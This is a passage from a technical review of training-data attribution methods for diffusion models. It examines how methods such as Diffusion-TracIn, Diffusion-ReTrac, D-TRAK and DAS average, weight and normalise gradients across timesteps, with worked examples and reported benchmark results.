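Xie and colleagues carry out the same rearrangement in their adaptation of TracIn, called Diffusion-TracIn. They define a separate TracIn score for each timestep, average the scores over all $T$ timesteps, and then move the average inside:

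$$\tau_i=\sum_k\eta_k\Big(\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t^{(k)}\Big)\cdot g_i^{(k)} .$$

As before, $k$ runs over the saved checkpoints. The query gradient $g_t^{(k)}$ also averages over several noise draws. The training gradient $g_i^{(k)}$ uses the timestep and noise that the training program drew for image $i$, so that the method replays what happened in training. In practice, Xie and colleagues replace the 1,000 query timesteps with a smaller, evenly spaced set.

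The order of operations does matter when a method does something nonlinear to each step's result. If the results at two timesteps are 1 and $-1$, squaring them and then averaging gives 1, but averaging them and then squaring gives 0.

### Matching the training timestep to the query timestep

The derivation also fails if the training gradient changes with the query's timestep. It may seem natural to compare like with like: to explain what the model did at timestep 600, noise each training photograph to timestep 600 as well. With a training gradient $\phi_{i,t}$ and a matrix $K_t$ for each timestep, the matched average is

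$$\frac1T\sum_t\phi_t^\top K_t\,\phi_{i,t} .$$

In an invented example with two timesteps and two parameters, every $K_t$ is the identity matrix, so each score is a dot product. The query gradients are $(1,0)$ at timestep 1 and $(0,1)$ at timestep 2. The training gradients are $(0,1)$ at timestep 1 and $(1,0)$ at timestep 2. Pairing each query gradient with each training gradient gives four possible products.

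| | Training gradient at timestep 1: (0, 1) | Training gradient at timestep 2: (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Query gradient at timestep 1: (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Query gradient at timestep 2: (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |

The matched average uses only the products on the diagonal, so it is $(0+0)/2=0$. Averaging gradients first gives $(0.5,0.5)$ for both the query and the training image, and the product is 0.5. That number is the average of all four entries. In general, averaging first gives

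$$\bar\phi^\top\bar\phi_i=\frac{1}{T^2}\sum_s\sum_t\phi_s^\top\phi_{i,t} ,$$

which includes a product for every pair of timesteps. With 10 timesteps, only 10 of the 100 products compare a timestep with itself. With 1,000 timesteps, it is 1,000 out of a million.

A cross-step term estimates how training on a photograph at one noise level affects the model's performance on the generated picture at another. These effects occur because the network uses the same parameters at every timestep. In the example, suppose the model is trained on the photograph once at each timestep, with step size $\eta$. The parameters move by $-\eta(0,1)$ and $-\eta(1,0)$, or $-\eta(1,1)$ in total. The average loss on the generated picture has gradient $(0.5,0.5)$, so training on the photograph lowers that loss by $\eta$ to first order, but the matched average gives the photograph a score of zero.

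Someone who wants to know what would happen without the photograph should therefore keep the cross-step terms. Deleting a photograph removes its training updates at all noise levels, and each update may have affected every generation step. The matched average measures only how much training at each noise level affected the model at that same level, which could still be useful for studying how a picture forms.

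How much the choice matters depends on the network. If gradients from different timesteps were nearly perpendicular, the cross-step terms would almost vanish. With an identity kernel, averaging first would then give the matched average divided by $T$, so the ranking of the training images would be the same.

Lin, Tao and colleagues (2024) describe both kinds of average in *Diffusion Attribution Score*. Their method, DAS, estimates how much removing a training image would change the network's noise predictions for the generated picture. In its full form, DAS computes a score at each timestep from that timestep's query gradients, training gradients, prediction errors and matrix, then averages the scores over timesteps.

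The formula treats each timestep almost as if it had its own network. It estimates the parameter change at timestep 600 from gradients and errors at that timestep alone, then makes a different estimate at timestep 300. But removing a photograph would produce one new set of parameters, which the model would use at both timesteps.

The full form also takes a lot of computation, because it needs a new matrix inverse for every timestep. To reduce this, Lin, Tao and colleagues propose a version that rescales the gradients and errors, averages them over timesteps, and applies the formula once. This also brings back the cross-step terms. Because DAS squares its result, the two versions would generally differ even if the training gradients were the same at every timestep.

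The version that needs less compute averages the errors and gradients separately and then multiplies them, which mixes timesteps in another way. In training, the update from an image depends on the product of the prediction error and the gradient of the prediction at the same timestep. Multiplying the averages also combines, for example, an error at timestep 100 with a gradient at timestep 800, which doesn't correspond to any training update. Unlike the cross-step terms between a training image and a query, these products have no obvious meaning.

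Averaging the gradients first also affects the matrix $\Phi^\top\Phi$. Suppose a training image's gradient along some direction is 3 at one timestep and $-1$ at another. The average is 1, so the image contributes 1 to the corresponding entry of the matrix. Squaring first and then averaging would give 5. TRAK uses the inverse of this matrix to shrink directions in which many training images have large gradients. A direction whose gradients change sign between timesteps may be shrunk much less if the averaging comes first.

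*Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (October 2026) keeps the timesteps matched for a different reason. It introduces *Concept Attribution through Dynamic Trajectories* (CADT), which tries to find the training images behind one feature of a generated picture, such as its colour or style. CADT runs the network twice on the same noisy image, with two prompts that differ only in that feature, and records how the internal activations differ. It does this at several timesteps for the generated picture and every training image, then joins each image's results into one long description. The argument for keeping timesteps separate is that two training images can have similar overall scores even if one matters early in denoising and the other late.

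CADT still gives each training image a single score. It splits the descriptions of the generated image and the training image into blocks, each for one timestep and one part of the network, then compares the matching blocks and adds up the results with fixed weights. Some blocks record the change from one timestep to the next, but it never compares an early block of the generated image with a late block of a training image. CADT also compares activations instead of estimating a change in parameters, so the argument for cross-step terms applies to it less directly.

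### How much each timestep counts

The simplest weighting is uniform, with $w_t=1/T$. It matches the usual training loss. An alternative comes from the bound on the likelihood that Ho and colleagues simplified to obtain that loss. As Zheng and colleagues write it, the weight of the squared error at timestep $t$ is proportional to

$$\frac{\beta_t^2}{2\sigma_t^2\,(1-\beta_t)(1-\bar\alpha_t)} ,$$

where $\sigma_t$ is the scale of the noise that the sampler adds. With the usual noise schedule and the common choice $\sigma_t^2=\beta_t$, this is about 0.5 at timestep 1, 0.01 at timestep 100 and 0.006 at timestep 500. The cleanest images count far more than the rest.

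The imbalance gets worse when a method uses only a few attribution timesteps. Zheng and colleagues space theirs evenly, so ten timesteps are 1, 101, 201 and so on up to 901. Under the weights above, timestep 1 would receive about 89% of the total weight with ten timesteps, 37% with 100, and 5% with all 1,000.

Zheng and colleagues tested both weightings with TRAK on CIFAR-2, a set of 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs of cars and horses. On generated images, with 100 attribution timesteps, the LDS was 12.05 for uniform weights and 3.83 for the weights of the bound. With all 1,000 timesteps, the scores were 15.46 and 5.80. These tests used a uniform loss as the output function. Uniform weights also did better when they used the bound as the output function, by 11.88 to 8.35 with 100 timesteps, so the advantage doesn't seem to come only from matching the weights of the output function.

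One possible explanation is that the weights play different roles on the two sides of the score. On the query side, they define the output function, so they depend on what one wants to explain. On the training side, they should match the loss the model was trained with, which was uniform here. Zheng and colleagues changed the weights on both sides. The theory would suggest attributing the bound by using its weights only for the query gradient and leaving the training gradients uniform.

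The spacing of the timesteps is also a form of weighting. The averaged form of Journey TRAK weights each inference step equally, so the parts of the timestep range where the sampler takes more steps count more. If the 50 steps are evenly spaced, this is close to a uniform average over all 1,000 timesteps. But if the sampler places step $i$ near timestep $0.4\,i^2$, the steps are concentrated at low noise. Half of them fall at or below timestep 250, so that quarter of the range gets half of the weight. The attribution score would therefore change with the sampler's settings even if the generated image barely changed.

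Zheng and colleagues tested an extreme case of uneven spacing on CIFAR-2, comparing gradients computed only at timesteps 1 to 100 with gradients computed at 100 timesteps spread evenly over the whole range. For TRAK on generated images, the LDS was 8.97 with the low timesteps and 16.13 with the even spread. The difference was much smaller for D-TRAK, their variant that replaces the diffusion loss with the average squared size of the predicted noise, which scored 25.16 and 26.02. How much ignoring high noise levels lowers the LDS therefore depends heavily on which quantity's gradient is used.

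Gradients are much larger at some timesteps than at others, so timesteps contribute unequally to the average even when their weights are equal. Some methods rescale the gradient at each timestep before averaging. For the query gradient, this is equivalent to choosing $w_t$ in inverse proportion to the gradient's length, so the linearity result still applies.

### Comparing the methods

The table lists the methods according to these choices. It includes the original Journey TRAK for comparison, although that method doesn't average over the query's timesteps.

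| Method | Noisy versions of the generated picture | Training side | What it averages | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journey TRAK, original | One-step estimates from the trajectory, re-noised | Gradients averaged over random timesteps | Nothing on the query side | None |
| Journey TRAK, averaged | Images from the trajectory | Gradients averaged over timesteps | Scores, equivalent to query gradients | Equal for each inference step |
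| TRAK and D-TRAK | Finished picture, re-noised | Gradients averaged over timesteps | Gradients | Equal for evenly spaced timesteps |
| Diffusion-TracIn | Finished picture, re-noised | Gradients at the timesteps used in training | Query gradients | Equal for evenly spaced timesteps |
| DAS, full form | Finished picture, re-noised | Gradients and errors at the query's timestep | Squared single-step results | Equal for each timestep |
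| DAS, cheaper form | Finished picture, re-noised | Gradients and errors averaged over timesteps | Rescaled gradients and errors | Equal after rescaling |
| CADT | Noisy images at selected timesteps | Activations at the query's timestep | Single-step comparisons | Fixed for each block |

Most pairs of methods differ in several columns, so a difference in their results can't be attributed to one choice. Even TRAK and the averaged form of Journey TRAK, one of the closest pairs, differ in both the kind of noisy image and the set of query timesteps. One could measure the effect of the noisy images alone by re-noising the finished picture to the same 50 timesteps that the sampler visited and changing nothing else. A similar test for cross-step terms would compare matched and averaged training gradients within a single method. This would take more computation, since the matched version needs a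 separate set of training gradients for every timestep, but it should be feasible on a dataset as small as CIFAR-2.

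## Why steps with large gradients dominate the average

Diffusion-TracIn weights the timesteps of the generated image equally, but those with longer gradients have more influence on the average. Training images have a similar problem, because the length of each one's gradient depends on a timestep that the training program picked at random. Xie and colleagues call this the timestep-induced norm bias. A gradient's norm is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

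### One timestep for each training image

At each checkpoint, Diffusion-TracIn averages the generated image's gradient over the whole range of timesteps (in practice, 50 evenly spaced ones). Each training image's gradient comes from the single timestep that the training program randomly drew for it, so the method needs a record of those draws.

TracIn usually uses between 3 and 20 checkpoints, so each photograph's score depends on at most 20 timesteps. With so few random draws, one photograph may get mostly noisy timesteps and another mostly clean ones. A full training run would even out most of this difference. Zheng and colleagues, for example, trained their CIFAR models for 200 epochs, which means they drew about 200 timesteps for each photograph.

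### How gradient length varies with the timestep

Xie and colleagues measured the effect on a model trained on their version of ArtBench-2, which contains 10,000 post-impressionist and ukiyo-e artworks. They plotted the gradient norms of 2,000 training images against the timesteps at which the model had trained on them. The norms rose with the noise level and peaked towards the noisy end. The images with the longest and shortest gradients didn't look unusual.

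They then computed the gradient for a single image at every timestep, at three stages of training, and again found the largest gradients at noisy timesteps. Within the same epoch, gradient size varied across timesteps in a similar way for other images, so the pattern seems to come mainly from how the model learns rather than from particular images.

They took 50 random images and found the timestep at which each one's gradient norm was largest. They then measured how far each image's training timestep was from this peak and ranked the image's gradient norm among those of all 10,000 images. At one checkpoint, the rank correlation between distance and rank was 0.7, with images trained closer to their peak tending to rank higher. In the fitted line, each additional timestep from the peak corresponded to a drop of about six places. The program draws timesteps at random, so the correlation can't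 come from certain kinds of image receiving noisier timesteps.

The researchers next tested whether the timestep affects the attribution scores. They chose 500 training images whose scores for a test image were close to zero and recomputed each training image's score at the timestep where its gradient was largest. They then ranked all 10,000 images again by the size of their scores. On average, the 500 images rose 4,287 places.

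This is a large change, but the 500 images started near the bottom, where almost any new score would have moved them up. If they were the lowest 500, replacing their scores with unrelated ones would have raised them by about 4,750 places on average. So the experiment is good evidence that a score depends heavily on the timestep, but not that the length of the gradient is the reason, because the gradient's direction also changes with the timestep. Changing only the length and keeping the original direction would have separated the two effects.

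There is a simple reason to expect length to matter, though. For any two vectors,

$$|g\cdot g_i|\le\|g\|\,\|g_i\| ,$$

so an image with a short gradient can't get a large score, while an image with a long one can get a large positive or negative score for almost any generated picture. Xie and colleagues describe such images as generally influential. In Tiny ImageNet, a collection of 100,000 small photographs, a picture of a nail on a white background ranked among the top images for both a red building and a bottle. One long gradient at a single checkpoint could be enough to put an image near the top for most test images.

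Models trained on Tiny ImageNet and CelebA, and a public CIFAR-10 model from Google, all had much larger gradients in some range of timesteps, but the range was not the same for every model. Xie and colleagues suspect that this pattern is related to models learning overall structure at noisy timesteps and fine detail at cleaner ones, but they leave a theoretical explanation to future work.

The trend also fades as training converges, but Diffusion-TracIn can't easily avoid it by using only late checkpoints, because the gradients at those checkpoints contain little information about how the model learned.

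### Scaling every gradient to unit length

Diffusion-ReTrac, the proposed fix, divides each gradient by its own length before averaging. With $\hat g=g/\|g\|$ and $m$ noise draws at each of the $T$ timesteps, the score becomes

$$\tau_i=\sum_k\eta_k\Big(\frac{1}{mT}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\hat g_{t,j}^{(k)}\Big)\cdot\hat g_i^{(k)} .$$

The dot product of two unit vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, so every comparison now gives a number between $-1$ and $1$. A timestep therefore can't dominate the average just because its gradients are large.

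In an invented example, a model has two parameters and a generated picture has two timesteps. The picture's gradient is $(0,1)$ at timestep 200 and $(10,0)$ at timestep 900. The training gradient is $(-0.28,\,0.96)$ for photograph A and $(0.6,\,-0.8)$ for photograph B. Both training gradients already have length 1, so only the picture's gradients need scaling.

| Photograph | Score at timestep 200 | Score at timestep 900 | Average | Average after scaling |
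|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.96 | −2.8 | −0.92 | 0.34 |
| B | −0.8 | 6 | 2.6 | −0.1 |

Going by the angles alone, A helps a lot at timestep 200 and hurts a little at timestep 900. In the plain average, the gradient at timestep 900 counts ten times as much as the one at timestep 200, so A appears harmful and B very helpful. After scaling, the score at timestep 900 is $-0.28$ for A and $0.6$ for B, and A ranks above B in the average.

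Suppose the training program had drawn a noisier timestep for B, making B's gradient ten times longer without changing its direction. B's plain average would be 26 instead of 2.6, and its scores for all other pictures would also grow tenfold. Diffusion-ReTrac's scores would stay the same.

### Airplanes and handwritten zeros

Xie and colleagues tested both methods on a model trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 airplanes and 200 handwritten zeros from the MNIST digit dataset. Because the two sources are obviously different, the top training images for a test airplane should presumably be airplanes, and those for a test zero should be zeros.

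Both methods traced the generated zeros correctly, but on airplanes Diffusion-TracIn did worse than picking training images at random. It often gave high scores to training images of zeros, and to largely the same ones for different airplanes. One zero ranked first for two different generated airplanes. The high-scoring zeros had mostly been sampled at timesteps where their gradient norms were at or near their peak.

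About 96% of the training images are airplanes, so even a random list of 200 images would contain only about 8 zeros. For 16 test airplanes, using all 1,000 timesteps, the top 200 images were 84.2% airplanes with Diffusion-TracIn (about 32 zeros) and 95.0% with Diffusion-ReTrac (about 10 zeros). Scaling therefore removed most of the zeros, but Diffusion-ReTrac's 200-image lists still contained slightly more of them than random lists would.

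The test also doesn't isolate the effect of the timestep. The zeros are rare and look nothing like airplanes, so the model probably has large gradients on them at many timesteps. Diffusion-ReTrac removes differences in gradient size whatever their cause, so the improvement could come partly from treating unusual images like ordinary ones.

On outlier detection, the two methods performed about equally well. Xie and colleagues scored each training image for its influence on itself, a common way to find outliers. Zeros made up 88.0% of the 200 highest-scoring images with Diffusion-TracIn and 84.5% with Diffusion-ReTrac. Outliers tend to have long gradients, so a method that favours long gradients can do well on this task. Someone who tested Diffusion-TracIn only on outlier detection would probably miss the bias.

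### Counting distinct images

The next experiment used ordinary datasets without added outliers. Xie and colleagues took 16 test images from each dataset, listed the top training images for each, and measured the share of the listed images that were distinct. A share of 1 means no training image appeared twice.

| Dataset | Top 10, Diffusion-TracIn | Top 10, Diffusion-ReTrac | Top 100, Diffusion-TracIn | Top 100, Diffusion-ReTrac |
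|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.313 | 0.956 | 0.269 | 0.876 |
| ArtBench-2 | 0.293 | 0.812 | 0.248 | 0.605 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.586 | 0.900 | 0.439 | 0.823 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.725 | 0.856 | 0.636 | 0.768 |

Diffusion-TracIn filled the 160 places in the 16 top-ten lists for CelebA with about 50 different faces, while Diffusion-ReTrac filled them with about 153. The difference was much smaller on CIFAR-10. Xie and colleagues think less varied datasets, such as one containing only faces, are more vulnerable to the bias.

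However, distinct lists aren't necessarily accurate. Choosing 160 faces at random from the 100,000 in the CelebA training set would give a share very close to 1, which is higher than Diffusion-ReTrac's. Some photographs may also affect many generated pictures, and a good method should list those repeatedly. The experiment is strong evidence that the two methods behave differently, and the repeated images in Diffusion-TracIn's lists look suspicious, but only retraining could show which lists contain the images that mattered. None of the tests of Diffusion-ReTrac involved retraining.

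### Normalising before or after averaging

Zheng and colleagues did test normalised scores against retrained models, but they divided by a length only after averaging each image's gradient over the attribution timesteps. Some of their baselines come in pairs that differ mainly in this division. The table gives the LDS of these baselines on generated images with 100 attribution timesteps. $K$ is the inverse matrix in the TRAK formula.

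| Score | CIFAR-2 | ArtBench-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product of gradients | 4.03 | 10.23 |
| Cosine of gradients | 3.92 | 10.71 |
| TracIn | 3.70 | 13.85 |
| TracIn with cosines | 3.30 | 14.27 |
| TRAK | 15.87 | 20.02 |
| TRAK, divided by the length of $\phi_i$ | 14.65 | 19.86 |
| TRAK, divided by the length of $K\phi_i$ | 15.91 | 19.78 |

Most of these differences are smaller than the reported uncertainty, and some are gains while others are losses. The clearest effect came from dividing TRAK by the length of the training gradient, which lowered the LDS by 1.22 points on generated CIFAR-2 images and by 2.13 points (from 23.59 to 21.46) on held-out photographs.

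This doesn't contradict the results for Diffusion-ReTrac, because dividing the average gradient by its length doesn't stop one timestep from dominating it. In the invented example, the picture's average gradient is $(5,\,0.5)$. Scaling it to length 1 gives about $(0.995,\,0.0995)$, which still points almost entirely in the direction of timestep 900. The scores become about $-0.18$ for A and $0.52$ for B, in the same order as before. Changing the order requires scaling each timestep's gradient separately before averaging.

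For the training images, dividing after averaging removes differences in overall gradient length between images. But these differences probably did less harm in Zheng and colleagues' experiments anyway. They computed every image's gradient at the same 10 or 100 timesteps, so no image got a long gradient by drawing an especially noisy timestep. Their main TRAK results also use only the final checkpoint, where gradient length should depend less on the timestep if their models behave like those of Xie and colleagues.

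Lin, Tao and colleagues normalised before averaging over timesteps. They tested D-TRAK and their own method, DAS, on CIFAR-2 with and without normalisation. Each cell gives the LDS without normalisation, then with it.

| Method and target | 10 timesteps | 100 timesteps | 1,000 timesteps |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-TRAK, generated images | 16.20 → 17.09 | 22.62 → 22.92 | 23.94 → 24.10 |
| DAS, generated images | 20.01 → 21.24 | 29.58 → 29.60 | 30.58 → 30.87 |
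| D-TRAK, held-out photographs | 24.78 → 26.11 | 30.81 → 31.50 | 32.37 → 32.51 |
| DAS, held-out photographs | 33.04 → 33.77 | 42.02 → 42.26 | 43.13 → 43.28 |

Normalisation raised the LDS in all twelve comparisons, but never by more than 1.33 points. The gains were largest with 10 timesteps and did not exceed 0.3 points with 1,000. Using more timesteps helped much more, and going from 10 to 100 raised the LDS of DAS on generated images by more than 8 points, with or without normalisation. The main results for DAS leave normalisation out to keep the comparison with other methods fair.

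It also isn't clear that this normalisation puts the timesteps on an equal footing. The published formula divides the gradient at timestep $t$ by

$$\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{T}g_j^2} ,$$

which is the same for every $t$. The square could refer to the length of the whole gradient or to each of its entries separately. In either case, a gradient entry that is ten times larger at timestep 900 than at timestep 200 is still ten times larger after the division. Liu and colleagues, on the other hand, describe DAS as normalising the whole gradient at each timestep, which would make it much more like Diffusion-ReTrac. If the experiments followed the published formula, the small gains must have another cause, such as a change in the relative weight of different images or different gradient entries.

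### Larger gains in two newer methods

Park, Lai and colleagues (2025) found a much larger benefit in *Concept-TRAK* from scaling each timestep's gradient to length 1. Their method looks for the training images behind one concept in a picture, such as a character or an artistic style. To test it, they gave Stable Diffusion a new word for a concept shown in a few example images, generated pictures with that word, and tried to find the examples among 100,000 other images. On 48 test cases, adding the scaling to the rest of the method raised the share of examples found in the top ten from 0.564 to 0.955.

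The test is quite different from the leave-one-out question, though. Park and colleagues trained only the representation of the new word and kept the network's parameters fixed, so the example images affected the generated pictures through that word without changing the network whose gradients the method compares. Success therefore shows that the method finds the right images, but not that it estimates how training on images changes the network.

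The method also replaces the diffusion loss with its own losses, which contain scaling constants. Normalisation makes these constants irrelevant, so no one has to choose them. This may account for part of the gain, in which case normalisation would help less with the ordinary diffusion loss.

The best evidence so far comes from Liu and colleagues, because they retrained their models. Their method, TID, compares gradients at the same noise level and normalises them separately for each image and each layer. In a simple linear layer, the gradient is the product of two vectors, the layer's inputs and the gradient at its outputs. TID scales both vectors to length 1, so their product also has length 1.

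In a removal test, Liu and colleagues deleted the top 2% of training images for every generated picture, all together, and as a control deleted an equal number of random images. They report the probability that a picture from the model retrained without the top images resembles its original less than the control model's picture does. A value of 0.5 means the method is no better than random deletion, and 1 means it always causes the larger change.

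On CIFAR-10, TID's average score across four measures of image similarity was 0.835. Restoring the gradient magnitudes lowered the average to 0.783, with a drop on all four measures. The drop in the average is about twice the standard error of TID's score over six runs, which was 0.027.

Liu and colleagues normalise gradients for a reason similar to the one behind Diffusion-ReTrac. Without normalisation, gradients at high noise levels can dominate the result and make the ranking depend on which levels the method happened to sample. But their experiment restored the differences in gradient length between noise levels, layers and images all at once, so it supports normalising gradients in this method but doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from balancing the noise levels. Normalising only across noise levels, while leaving the relative gradient lengths of layers and images unchanged,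 would show this.

### What normalising throws away

TracIn's estimate depends on the length of each gradient. If training uses plain gradient steps, an image with a gradient ten times longer moves the parameters ten times as far. In their ideal form, TracIn scores also add up to the total fall in the loss during training, but they no longer do if the gradients are scaled.

Whether the timestep effect counts as a bias therefore depends on the question being asked. For someone studying one particular update, it matters that the program happened to draw a noisy timestep. An artist who wants credit would presumably not want how much they get to depend on that draw, especially when the score uses only a few updates out of hundreds.

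Scaling the gradients of the generated picture creates a different problem, because the result no longer estimates the effect on the average loss. The gradient of the average loss is the plain average of the gradients at each timestep. Where the gradient is short, small changes to the parameters barely affect the loss, yet Diffusion-ReTrac gives that timestep as much weight as any other. The direction of a short gradient may also depend mostly on the random noise draw, and scaling it up would amplify that randomness. The LDS tests of Zheng and colleagues and of Lin, Tao and colleagues use the average loss as the output function, which may be one reason to expect only small gains from normalisation in those tests.

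Xie and colleagues acknowledge that some differences in gradient norm are informative. They divide the norm of a training gradient into a natural part, which depends on the image, and a part that depends on the timestep. Full scaling removes both parts. In the test with airplanes and zeros, it gave some airplanes high scores for generated zeros. Many of these airplanes were centered on dark backgrounds, like the digits.

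Xie and colleagues also tried a compromise called guided normalisation, which computes the gradient norm of every training image at the same timestep, so the remaining differences in norm come from the images. The longest gradient keeps its full length, and the others shrink in proportion to their norms, down to a chosen minimum. The results fell between those of the two main methods. Some repeated images came back, and so did some zeros among the top images for airplanes. They saw no convincing improvement and kept the simpler scaling.

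Another option is to average each training gradient over the same set of timesteps at every checkpoint, as Zheng and colleagues did for their TracIn baseline. This removes the randomness of sampling timesteps and keeps the natural differences between images, although the noisiest timesteps can still dominate each average. It also no longer replays training exactly, and it takes more computation. With 10 timesteps and 4 checkpoints, a training set of 50,000 images needs 2 million gradients instead of 200,000.

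## Which quantity to average

Every averaging scheme averages the gradient of some quantity, and most use the diffusion loss on the re-noised picture. The loss is the natural choice because training minimises it and because it is mathematically linked to the probability of generating the picture. However, its gradient has often given worse scores than the gradients of other quantities, some of which have no theoretical justification.

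### From probability to squared error

Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues (2024), in *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models*, suggest that the most natural question about a generated picture is how each training image affected the probability of generating it. That probability is hard to compute because countless sampling trajectories could produce the same picture. The variational bound, which Ho and colleagues simplified to get their training loss, avoids this problem because it uses only noisy versions of the picture.

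Take the picture of the horse, add noise to reach timestep $t$, and consider what the slightly cleaner image $x_{t-1}$ might be. Someone who knew the finished picture could work out the correct normal distribution for $x_{t-1}$. The model has its own normal distribution, which depends on the noise it predicts. If both have standard deviation $\sigma_t$, the KL divergence (a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another) is the squared distance between their means $\mu$ and $\mu_\theta$, divided by $2\sigma_t^2$. The formulas for the two means are the same except that one contains the true noise and the other the predicted noise, so

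$$\frac{\|\mu-\mu_\theta\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2}=\frac{\beta_t^2}{2\sigma_t^2(1-\beta_t)(1-\bar\alpha_t)}\,\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\big\|^2 .$$

The bound sums these terms over the timesteps. Apart from a constant and a slightly different term at the last step, the sum is an upper bound on the image's negative log-probability.

The loss is therefore only an indirect measure of the probability. A training image could change the bound without changing the probability, because the gap between them can also change. The loss also leaves out the fraction in front of the squared error, so it weights the timesteps differently from the bound.

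### Replacing the loss with the size of the predicted noise

Zheng and colleagues started by applying TRAK to the diffusion loss, and found by chance that gradients of other functions gave a higher LDS. Their method, D-TRAK, keeps the TRAK formula but computes all the gradients, for the generated picture and for the training images, from the average squared size of the predicted noise:

$$\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\,\big\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\big\|^2 .$$

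The squared norm of the predicted noise is the diffusion loss with the true noise replaced by zero. It doesn't measure how well the model fits the image, since a good prediction and a bad one can have the same norm.

Zheng and colleagues tried several such functions on CIFAR-2. The table gives the LDS with 100 attribution timesteps and gradients shortened to 4,096 numbers.

| Function whose gradient the method uses | Generated images | Held-out photographs |
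|---|---|---|
| Diffusion loss (TRAK) | 12.05 | 19.50 |
| Variational bound | 3.83 | 9.07 |
| Squared size of the predicted noise | 22.62 | 30.81 |
| Length of the predicted noise | 21.99 | 30.36 |
| Sum of absolute values | 22.44 | 30.91 |
| Average of the predicted values | 20.82 | 29.15 |
| Largest absolute value | 8.11 | 11.54 |

In every row, the LDS measures how well the scores predict the diffusion loss of retrained models. Even the plain average of the predicted noise values did much better than the loss, whose gradient should be ideal for this. The largest absolute value probably did badly because it depends on only one of the 3,072 numbers in each prediction.

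### The interpolation experiment

To compare the loss with the squared size, Zheng and colleagues wrote out both gradients. Let $J$ be the Jacobian of the predicted noise, a matrix with one row for each predicted value, containing that value's gradient with respect to the parameters. Then

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta\|^2=\mathbb{E}\big[2(\epsilon_\theta-\epsilon)^\top J\big],\qquad \nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\|\epsilon_\theta\|^2=\mathbb{E}\big[2\,\epsilon_\theta^\top J\big].$$

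Both are weighted sums of the rows of $J$. The loss weights each row by the error of the prediction, and D-TRAK weights it by the prediction itself. Zheng and colleagues concluded that D-TRAK retains more of the information in $J$. They then tested a family of gradients that mixes the two kinds of weight:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[2\big(\eta\,\epsilon_\theta-(1-\eta)\,\epsilon\big)^\top J\big].$$

Setting $\eta=1$ gives D-TRAK. Setting $\eta=0.5$ gives half the gradient of the true loss, which ranks the training images in the same order as TRAK. At $\eta=0$ the weights are the true noise with its sign reversed. The LDS was lowest at $\eta=0.5$, the setting that corresponds to the true loss, and rose towards both ends.

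A made-up example with two predicted values suggests why moving away from the true loss helps in both directions. Suppose the true noise is $(1,\,-0.5)$ and the network predicts $(0.9,\,-0.6)$.

| $\eta$ | Weights on the two rows of $J$ |
|---|---|
| 0 | (−2, 1) |
| 0.5 (the loss) | (−0.1, −0.1) |
| 1 (D-TRAK) | (1.8, −1.2) |

The weights at the two ends are nearly opposite. An attribution score multiplies the generated image's gradient by the training image's gradient, so reversing the sign of both doesn't change the score. Both ends should therefore rank the training images similarly. In the middle, the prediction and the true noise almost cancel, leaving only the small errors.

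Those errors may be a poor guide to influence. Park and colleagues point out that randomness enters the loss gradient twice, through the noisy input and through the true noise in the error, so a reliable estimate needs a lot of averaging. With D-TRAK, randomness enters only through the input. This is probably part of the explanation, but it doesn't account for the good results near $\eta=0$, where the weights consist almost entirely of the true noise. D-TRAK also remained more than 8 points ahead on generated images after averaging over all 1,000 timesteps.

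The results also depend on the stage of training. D-TRAK had its highest LDS at the final checkpoint, while TRAK scored higher at an earlier checkpoint than at the final one. On ArtBench-2, TRAK came close to D-TRAK when it used its best checkpoint and 1,000 timesteps. The loss gradient may become less informative as training converges and the errors shrink. But choosing the best checkpoint requires an LDS benchmark, and people may have only the final model.

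Zheng and colleagues offer no theoretical explanation for their results. They note a similar pattern in classifiers, where the developers of TRAK got worse results from the gradient of the loss than from the gradient of a function of the loss, even when predicting the loss itself.

### Comparing the predictions of two models

Lin, Tao and colleagues proposed a reason for the poor results of the loss. A change in loss compares each model with the true noise, but it doesn't compare the two models with each other. If the true noise in one pixel is 1, a model that predicts 0.9 and a model that predicts 1.1 have the same loss, even though their predictions differ by 0.2. DAS therefore aims to measure the difference between the predictions directly:

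$$\tau_i=\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\big\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)-\epsilon_{\theta_{-i}}(x_t,t)\big\|^2 .$$

As before, $\theta_{-i}$ stands for the parameters after training without image $i$, and $x_t$ is a re-noised copy of the generated picture. The formula comes from the same calculation as the bound, with the retrained model's distribution in place of the correct one.

The derivation is easiest to follow if each noise prediction is a single number. At timestep $t$, let $g_t$ be the gradient of the prediction for the generated picture and $g_{i,t}$ the gradient of the prediction for training image $i$. Let $r_{i,t}$ be the error for training image $i$, the predicted noise minus the true noise, and let $H_t=\sum_j g_{j,t}\,g_{j,t}^\top$.

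1. Linearise the network. The change in the prediction for the generated picture is then about $g_t\cdot(\theta_{-i}-\theta)$.

2. Estimate the change in parameters. At the end of training, the contributions $r_{j,t}\,g_{j,t}$ of all the images to the gradient cancel. Removing image $i$ leaves a gradient of $-r_{i,t}\,g_{i,t}$ and changes the matrix to $H_t-g_{i,t}\,g_{i,t}^\top$. One step of Newton's method, which jumps to the minimum of a quadratic approximation to the loss, gives

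$$\theta_{-i}-\theta\approx\big(H_t-g_{i,t}\,g_{i,t}^\top\big)^{-1}g_{i,t}\,r_{i,t} .$$

3. Avoid a separate inverse for every training image. An identity called the Sherman–Morrison formula turns the last expression into

$$\theta_{-i}-\theta\approx\frac{H_t^{-1}g_{i,t}\,r_{i,t}}{1-h_{i,t}},\qquad h_{i,t}=g_{i,t}^\top H_t^{-1}g_{i,t} .$$

The number $h_{i,t}$ is the leverage of image $i$, which measures how much the fit to that image depends on the image itself.

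4. Put this into the linearised prediction and square the result:

$$\tau_i(t)=\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\left[\left(\frac{g_t^\top H_t^{-1}g_{i,t}\,r_{i,t}}{1-h_{i,t}}\right)^{2}\right].$$

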